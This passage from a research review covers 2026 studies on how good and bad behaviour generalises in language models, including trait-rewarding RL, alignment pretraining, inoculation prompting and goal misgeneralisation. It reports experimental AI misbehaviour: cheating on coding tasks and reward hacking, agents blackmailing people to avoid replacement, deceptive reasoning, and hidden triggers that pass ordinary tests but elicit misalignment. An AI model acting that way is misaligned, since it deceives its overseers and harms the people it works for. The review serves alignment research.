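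Evans thinks larger models are not immune and could do more damage if they became misaligned, because they are better at deception and sabotage. A model can also seem to have recovered when it has not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that passed the usual test after corrective training but still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled its original coding data. Developers also cannot rely on checking the training data alone, because Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

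## Does good behaviour taught in one domain carry over to others?

If training on bad car advice can lead a model to suggest robbing a bank, training on good health advice might make it more honest about code. This would help developers, who can't train a model on every situation in which it might lie or cheat. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026).

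### Rewarding beneficial traits

The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each testing one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, the user wants to update the software of 620 working robots to make their lights look brighter before a VIP arrives in 50 minutes. A good answer would avoid making a risky update to the whole fleet just for appearances.

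These conversations made up 5% of the data in an RL run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computation on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

The researchers then used 53 evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, that were independent of the trait conversations. These covered deception, safety, health and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. These calculations account for chance variation between test answers but not between training runs, so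 they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

### Training on health alone

The twelve training domains probably overlapped somewhat with the evaluations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model whose 5% came only from health conversations, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, significantly on 14, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. The table shows four of the results; higher scores mean better behaviour.

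| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The coding result is the most impressive, because health advice has little to do with programming. The paper's claim that health training reduced general misalignment is less well supported than its other claims, because the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

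In the reverse experiment, the trait data covered every domain except health and science. The model trained on it still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that used criteria written by physicians.

The health data covered a narrow subject, but training on it rewarded conduct that applies more widely. For example, training on a health conversation can reward a model for withdrawing a claim about a study it cannot verify, which is useful in any subject. This fits the finding that emergent misalignment depends more on the kind of task than on the subject.

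University researchers Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a much smaller model in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. The model had 7 billion weights and initially gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned versions of it on 1,000 examples, half of them good responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Every version became much safer on a general test and in categories left out of its training. Even the least improved version gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often.

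These models learned by imitation, so good behaviour can spread without reinforcement learning. But they were generalising less far than from health to code, since the training and the tests both used harmful requests. Earlier work had shown that weakening refusals in one area weakens them in others, so it is unsurprising that strengthening them spreads too.

### Better judgement or more caution?

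A model could score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. On OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the baseline refused 13.2% of the time and the trait-trained model 23.9%. In everyday conversations, their refusal rates were 1.5% and 2.7%.

To see whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on cases where neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the gains average only 0.061 and vary widely.

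| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |

Refusals seem to account for much of the improvement on scheming and deception, while the gains on coding and medicine also reflect better answers. Refusing is sometimes the right response, so a gain from refusals can still be real.

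Another possibility is that the conversations themselves improved the model, regardless of what was rewarded. The researchers tested this by training a model on the same conversations but rewarding it for general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas training with the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven.

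The trait-trained model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic, which should look less like a test. The model did better on 14 of these, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. Its abilities did not decline, and its score on a software engineering test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

### Resistance to later harmful training

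The researchers first tried to undo the good behaviour with prompts. When they instructed the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the trait-trained model ignore instructions in general. However, all five evaluations concerned health, which was one of the training domains.

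The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model without RL | Model with trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

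Both models got much worse at health advice, but the damage spread to other areas far less in the trait-trained model. The comparison model had received no RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might give the same protection. Fine-tuning the baseline from their other experiments would have shown whether the protection came from the trait training or from RL in general.

### Teaching good behaviour through documents

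Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before it starts acting as an assistant. Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*, the first controlled study of whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave.

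Researchers wrote questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it a good and a bad action. For some of these questions, they had language models generate millions of documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faced a similar choice. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

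| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and it also helped on questions without matching documents. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the bad action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples lowered average ability by two to four points.

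But all these questions offered two written options, and choosing the better one is easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues also did not use RL, and found that their documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up the method. They started with a pretrained OpenAI model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. They then used fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and similar problems to teach all three to reason, without any safety training.

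On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models finished in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on most of the seven chat evaluations. The model trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and the one trained on good documents was less likely to blackmail someone. Both scored at least as well on every chat evaluation as the model trained without the documents. All three had about the same average score on tests where they acted as agents, for example by writing code or handling logs.

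The effect of the documents therefore faded as the tests became less like them, much as Li, Dai and colleagues found for emergent misalignment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that even bad examples may help by making the model more aware of how AIs go wrong, so that it learns good behaviour more easily during RL. They did not test this explanation. Tice and colleagues had seen a hint of the same effect when their model trained on bad examples behaved better after fine-tuning than the one trained on ordinary text.

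### Why did the rewards work better than the documents?

The two OpenAI studies differ in several ways at once. In one, the model wrote answers and was rewarded for good conduct, while in the other it learned to predict documents about AIs. The reward clearly mattered in the first study, because changing only the reward removed the gains from the trait conversations. The studies also differed in the order of training. The trait conversations were part of the final RL run, so no later training could weaken their effect before the main evaluations, whereas the documents came before a long stage that rewarded only correct reasoning.

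In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how easily later training can override what a model learned from documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter also made the most profit. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the training decisions (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation.

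The effect also depended on the training method. In another model, documents about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points when the later training used imitation, but only by 8 points when it used RL without written reasoning. The model had still learned what the documents contained. With written reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoted it, and then chose profit anyway.

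Documents seem to work best when combined with examples of the behaviour they describe. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they fine-tuned two models on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and it came to prefer cheaper art and transport. The other had first been trained on documents that explained them as an expression of American values, and its political opinions became more pro-American.

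The same researchers then tested AI agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by harming someone. Documents and example conversations together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither worked nearly as well alone. Korbak and colleagues had left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so their model had no examples of good conduct for the documents to explain.

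Fiction alone is probably not the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the company's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. With enough of this material, a model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through RL. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's rewarded mathematics and code.

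Kutasov and colleagues also found that explanations mattered more than examples of the right action. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. These results support using realistic conversations, but they cannot fully explain OpenAI's negative result, because Tice and colleagues' documents also gave the AI's reasons.

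Researchers disagree about how early the documents should come. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1% of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead inserted short first-person comments, based on a list of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, a model with 3 billion weights that read these comments from the beginning chose risky actions less often than one that read them only at the end. The gap was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for smaller models with less training. Adding the comments only at the end was enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

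Neither study followed this with long RL on reasoning, so we do not know whether earlier insertion would have changed OpenAI's result. The success of the trait rewards does show that a lesson can carry over to other domains without being taught early. A fairer comparison would be to teach the same traits to one model through documents and to another through rewards, then give both the same further training.

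### Do good models share one disposition?

One explanation for the spread from health to code is that training strengthens a general disposition to behave well. If models differ mainly in how much of this disposition they have, those that do well on one alignment evaluation should also do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they ranked the models on both and calculated Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

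ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ adds up the squared differences. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The average correlation was very weak, at 0.107, so a model's rank on one evaluation is usually a poor predictor of its rank on another. With 13 models, a correlation of this size means that a model's two ranks typically differ by 5.0 places, compared with 5.3 for unrelated rankings. Randomly shuffling the scores nearly always gave an average correlation between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relation is probably real.

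Tests of similar behaviour, such as two tests of flattery, often agreed more closely than the average suggests. A single common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, more than the 15.3 to 20.8% expected by chance. But some of the agreement comes from general ability. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation between tests fell to 0.063. All the models also came from one company, whose newer models may have improved on several tests for separate reasons.

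The training experiments are better evidence, because they changed the rewards and measured what else changed. But several narrower dispositions could also explain their results. Honesty alone could improve a model's medical advice, its reports about its own work and its conduct on a coding test, without making it fairer or more willing to accept shutdown. Del Pinal and colleagues found that more specific traits can spread too. Models fine-tuned on a few kinds of safety answers written from a consequentialist viewpoint, which judges actions by their results, later agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with rule-based ethics. Training on rule-based answers had the opposite effect, and a single "good assistant" character would not explain this difference.

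OpenAI has an interest in its training methods succeeding, and it chose the traits, trained the models and built many of the evaluations. Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because the standard RL data and some of the tests are private. In the company's favour, many of the other tests are public, the paper reports the rise in refusals, and OpenAI had published its negative result with documents three months earlier. An independent group could test the main claim by rewarding good conduct in health alone in several copies of an open model. It could then train them further on mathematics and code to see whether the improvement lasts.

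## Can a trained behaviour be confined to its domain?

Developers sometimes want a behaviour to stay within its domain. A security company, for example, might want a model that writes flawed code to test its tools but is honest about everything else. Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of narrow result by changing the learning schedule, and did not find it. Stopping training early is also unreliable. It often worked for Schreiber and Goldstein with insecure code, but with reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early and they could not separate it from learning the task.

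The underlying difficulty is that training on one domain measures the model's answers only in that domain. Suppose two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, give identical answers to medical questions but different answers to everything else. Then

L(θ₁) = L(θ₂),

where L is the average loss on the medical examples. The medical data cannot favour one over the other, so the result depends on which is easier to reach from the starting weights. A developer who wants a particular result outside medicine has to add information about what should happen there.

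Selective generalisation means training a model so that its abilities improve broadly but unwanted behaviour does not spread. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this. Because nobody can write examples of good conduct for every other situation, the researchers used a small set, called proxy examples, to stand in for the rest.

### Three ways to use proxy examples

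The simplest method is to mix the proxy examples into the training data, perhaps with extra weight. The developer must know what a good answer looks like and roughly where the unwanted behaviour might appear.

A second method penalises the model for changing its predictions on the proxy examples. Training then minimises

J(θ) = L(θ) + λ × KL(θ, θ₀),

where L is the loss on the task, θ the current weights and θ₀ the original ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the proxy examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the predictions move apart. With λ = 0.1, a change that produced a divergence of 0.37 would lower the total only if it reduced the task loss by more than 0.037. The developer does not need to know the right answers, but must trust the original model outside the domain, since the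 penalty preserves its faults too.

Gradient projection alters the training step itself. If g is the gradient of the task loss and a is the gradient of the loss on the proxy examples, the software replaces g with

g(new) = g − ((g · a) / (a · a)) × a.

For example, if g = (3, 4) and a = (1, 0), the new gradient is (0, 4). This removes the part of the step that would directly change the loss on the proxy examples, but it protects other behaviour only if that behaviour depends on the weights in a similar way as that loss does.

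### The medical and mathematics experiments

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on harmful medical advice. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere. They had about 300 proxy examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, less than a quarter as many as the training examples. Another model scored answers from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's answers never scored below 80, so the researchers counted anything lower as misaligned.

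They also tried preference tuning on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, a penalty on changes in the model's internal activity, and two methods that restrict how the weights can change. For most methods, they varied the strength and plotted how well the model learned the task against how well it behaved elsewhere. Bad behaviour spreads if the penalty is very weak, but if it is very strong, the model behaves well even in medicine, which means it hasn't learned the task. A better method gives more good behaviour elsewhere at the same level of task performance.

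No method avoided this trade-off, but the KL penalty and preference tuning came closest. Mixing in the proxy examples without extra weight made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model then learned less of the task.

A reader asked why the penalty worked so much better than mixing, since both used the same examples. One of the researchers replied that the original model had not written the proxy answers, so mixing taught it the peculiarities of that dataset, whereas the penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Some of the answers were also not very good, because their dataset only marked them as better than an alternative.

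In the second experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion weights, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model always agreed. Training improved the model's mathematics, including on remainder problems, which were absent from the training data. It also made the model agree more often with false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even when it could answer correctly if asked directly.

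The proxy examples here showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honesty, and the penalties on changed predictions and internal activity also looked promising. But results varied widely across the six training runs for each method, so this ranking is uncertain. The subject of the proxy examples also mattered, since only examples about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with false claims about common divisors.

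A simpler experiment shows why. The researchers taught a model to assign colours to points, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word. When they then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category usually repaired the model's answers for that word and little else. With five words, the repair often spread to other categories. Words about negative emotions, which are close in subject to the changed words, were the hardest to protect. A developer therefore probably needs the most proxy examples just outside the domain, where the right behaviour is hardest to determine.

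### Better examples, and penalties that block learning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had more success with mixing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice or insecure code and mixed in 5% harmless examples from a general dataset. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice. A good method gives a low percentage on general questions and a high one on medical questions.

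| Method | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| KL penalty | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75 | 52.47 |
| Random harmless examples | 4.42 | 52.00 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.48 | 52.35 |

To select examples, the researchers scored each harmless answer by

s = (L(misaligned) − L(aligned)) / (L(aligned) + ε),

where L(misaligned) is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on that answer, L(aligned) is the loss of a well-behaved model, and ε is a small constant. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would be much less likely to write the answer, so training on it works against misalignment. The researchers left out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. The method requires some misaligned models for comparison, but these can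 come from other domains. Examples selected with models trained on medical, legal and security advice also worked for insecure code.

Five per cent of the 5,400 training examples is 270, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used, so the number of examples does not explain why mixing worked better here. The harmless examples probably covered more subjects and were of better quality. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used a more diverse set. Kaczér and colleagues would also have missed milder changes, because they counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30.

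The KL penalty preserved the medical behaviour less well because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples, where it discouraged the change that the training was meant to produce. On algebra problems in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy, compared with 0 to 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not reduce performance on questions in Faroese, so it does not block all learning of unfamiliar material. Most of these results come from single training runs.

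Applying the penalty outside the domain causes a different problem if the developer wants some of what the model learns to generalise. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. They wanted the models to answer in French everywhere without any of the harmful behaviour. Across nine experiments, a KL penalty on neutral examples did worst of the four existing methods they tested. The penalty suits a developer who wants to confine everything the model learns, but it restricts wanted and unwanted traits alike.

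### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting can separate two such traits without examples from other domains. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains as usual and then removes the request. Two groups introduced the method independently in October 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

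Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, still often in capitals. They also trained models on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour without it.

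They think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. If the instruction already makes malicious answers likely, a general change of character can reduce the loss by less. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not work, which supports this explanation. An instruction that relied on an invented association also worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association. The explanation fits the earlier control in which users asked for insecure code, since the request acts as a kind of inoculation.

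Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings: cheating on coding tests, agreeing with wrong answers, writing toxic replies and relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In one experiment they trained a model only on programs that cheated. With the two best instructions, it wrote more correct programs than before training, presumably because the cheating examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

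To use inoculation, the developer has to know which behaviour is unwanted and be able to describe it. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case no instruction brought it out, so this check could not identify the best one. Wording also matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked.

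Inoculation has also worked in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on almost every problem when the training instruction was present and almost never without it. Riché and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in the company's own RL training. But in Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment, inoculation only halved a small model's misalignment rate, though it did better in a larger one.

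An instruction also fails if the model cannot or will not follow it. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher and wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher. The model could not write the cipher on request, so an instruction did not help. They instead trained an adapter, a separate set of added weights, to produce the cipher. They attached it while the model learned the task and removed it afterwards. The model then learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also gave the best average balance across the nine experiments, but the uncertainty was too large to show how much better they were.

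### Does the instruction inoculate or just act as a cue?

A model may also learn to show a trait only when the training prompt is present, regardless of the prompt's content. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* with irrelevant instructions, such as a fact about Venus or a statement that the assistant was a perfume designer. In five of seven experimental settings, training with at least one irrelevant instruction noticeably suppressed some trait once the researchers removed the instruction. Real inoculation instructions often weakened the wanted trait as well.

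When Riché and Warncke used thousands of different wordings of the inoculation instruction, the wanted trait usually recovered, but in most settings the unwanted one did too. They ran each condition only once. They still think that when inoculation works well, it does so mainly as intended, but some of its measured success comes from the change of prompt between training and testing.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace the problem to using the same instruction on every example, which leaves no evidence in the data about how the model should behave without it. They instead keep the instruction on examples with the unwanted trait and pair safe examples with varied prompts, including some that forbid the trait. Each training run used 5,000 examples, of which 3,750 showed both traits and 1,250 were repeats drawn from 250 safe examples.

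Across five settings, this reduced unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it to about the level of a model trained only on safe data. It also preserved more of the wanted trait. Treating bad examples as safe quickly brought the unwanted trait back, while treating safe examples as bad did little harm, so a developer should inoculate any doubtful example. But the exact training instruction still triggered the unwanted behaviour, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test whether the result lasts through later RL.

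### Behaviour that appears only under some condition

A model with a remaining trigger can pass every ordinary test and still misbehave when the trigger appears in a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* reports this for mixing as well as inoculation. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

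Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a larger effect. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The good results from proxy examples could likewise depend on how the questions were asked. Kaczér and colleagues used three question formats, which cover some possible triggers but leave out many others.

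The researchers also tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against the 90 facts that lead a model to call itself Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction. With the instruction, the rate was nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often led them to give the name. Even the control in which users asked for insecure code showed more misalignment than it had seemed to, since GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions resembled those requests.

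Training the model on answers it had written itself under the instruction reduced this problem. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, the exact instruction produced misalignment 11.6% of the time after this training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. This method is closer to RL, but it did not help every model.

A prompt's wording does not reliably predict whether it will trigger a trained behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of bad advice. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% of the time with the instruction used in training. For other prompts, the researchers compared the model's internal activity just before it answered with its average activity on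 the training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. Developers could use such measurements to choose prompts for testing, but only if they knew which training context to suspect.

Adding clean data can even create a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation instruction. The model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. They then trained it on a mixture of the same size in which 80% of the examples were the original model's own answers under a normal prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the inoculation instruction but did not change under the normal prompt.

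Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which in outline is

trait = a × task + b × trigger,

where "task" and "trigger" are 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every bad example contains both and shows the trait, so the bad data requires only that a + b = 1. The model can attribute much of the trait to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which requires a = 0 and therefore b = 1. The contrast that Dymkiewicz and colleagues use to keep a trait away from ordinary prompts can thus also tie it more firmly to the trigger.

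Random testing is a poor way to find rare triggers. If a trigger appears in a share q of prompts and always causes bad behaviour, the probability that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A model that answers a million prompts would receive the trigger about 100 times. Developers can improve their chances of finding it by building tests from features of the training data, such as fish or Python strings. But if they do not know some of the data was bad, they may have no reason to test the feature that acts as the trigger.

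## What goals does training on many tasks select for?

A model with no hidden trigger can still pass every ordinary test for the wrong reason, if the aim it learned coincided with the intended one throughout training. When the two aims differ in a new setting, the model may keep its skill but pursue the wrong aim, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to run right, which had earned just as much reward in training as going for the coin.

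An obvious remedy is to put the coin in different places during training, so that running right is no longer enough to earn reward. More varied training should rule out more such wrong aims. But it also favours aims that earn reward in every task, such as working out what earns reward and doing it. A developer cannot infer from the orthogonality thesis which aim training is likely to produce.

### Goals that outlast their training

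Language models go through several kinds of training in sequence, so an aim learned in one stage might survive the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small networks that navigated mazes. Each training maze contained an object, which was a coloured shape such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on one of eight second objects, which gave 108 agents. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The tests used 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

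Nothing in the training determined these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents still valued the features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them.

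Brown and Young explain this with a model in which every feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
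| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage has only 2 points left to add, which it divides between "red" and "ring". The agent then values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, although it trained on the ring last. If both are in the maze, and we ignore the small chance that it reaches neither, the model gives

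P(red cross) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5 − 4)) = 0.73.

The real agents showed the same three effects as the table: old values persisted, shared features gained value, and new features gained less than they would have alone. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of the stages explained little of the variation overall, since a version of the model that left out order did almost as well. A version that used only the last goal did worse. These results show that a new narrow goal need not replace an old one, but they are weak evidence about language models because the experiments used simple mazes, one type of network and one training run per agent.

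### Why variety may favour general motives

The maze agents had at most two goals, whereas developers use RL to train language models on many kinds of task. A grader, such as a program that runs tests, scores the model's answers. A trick for winning one game is useless in a programming exercise, but reasoning about what the grader will reward could help with both. Acting on this reasoning is called reward-seeking. A model can earn high rewards without it, as the CoinRun agents did.

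One way to think about the question is as selection between patterns of thought. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and can gain or lose influence during training. A post from early 2026, *Physics of RL*, applies this idea to reward-seeking with a toy model. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about the grader or relies on a "local skill", meaning habits that work in that task but may be no use elsewhere. Its expected reward on the task is

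R = p × g + (1 − p) × h,

where p is the probability that it reasons about the grader, g is its average reward when it does, and h is its average reward when it doesn't.

Training changes p, g and h together. If we differentiate R, the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a rate proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (g − h).

The log-odds of success with the local skill rise at a rate proportional to

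(1 − p) × h × (1 − h).

Under the first formula, reward-seeking spreads faster the more it helps, but hardly spreads at all if the model almost never tries it. Suppose it occurs in 1% of attempts and earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.4 for the local skill. Reward-seeking then spreads at a rate of about 0.004, while the local skill improves at about 0.24, which is 60 times as fast. The local skill may well catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

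Adding tasks can reverse this. Suppose that learning to reason about the grader in one task has a tenth of the same effect in every other task, and that local skills do not transfer at all. With N similar tasks, the rate for reward-seeking is multiplied by

1 + 0.1 × (N − 1).

With 100 tasks the rate is about 0.04, well below 0.24. With 1,000 tasks it is about 0.40, so reward-seeking gains faster from the start. If reward-seeking initially occurred in 0.1% of attempts, reaching the same point would take about ten times as many tasks. Simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more tasks it needs to dominate, and the relation is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

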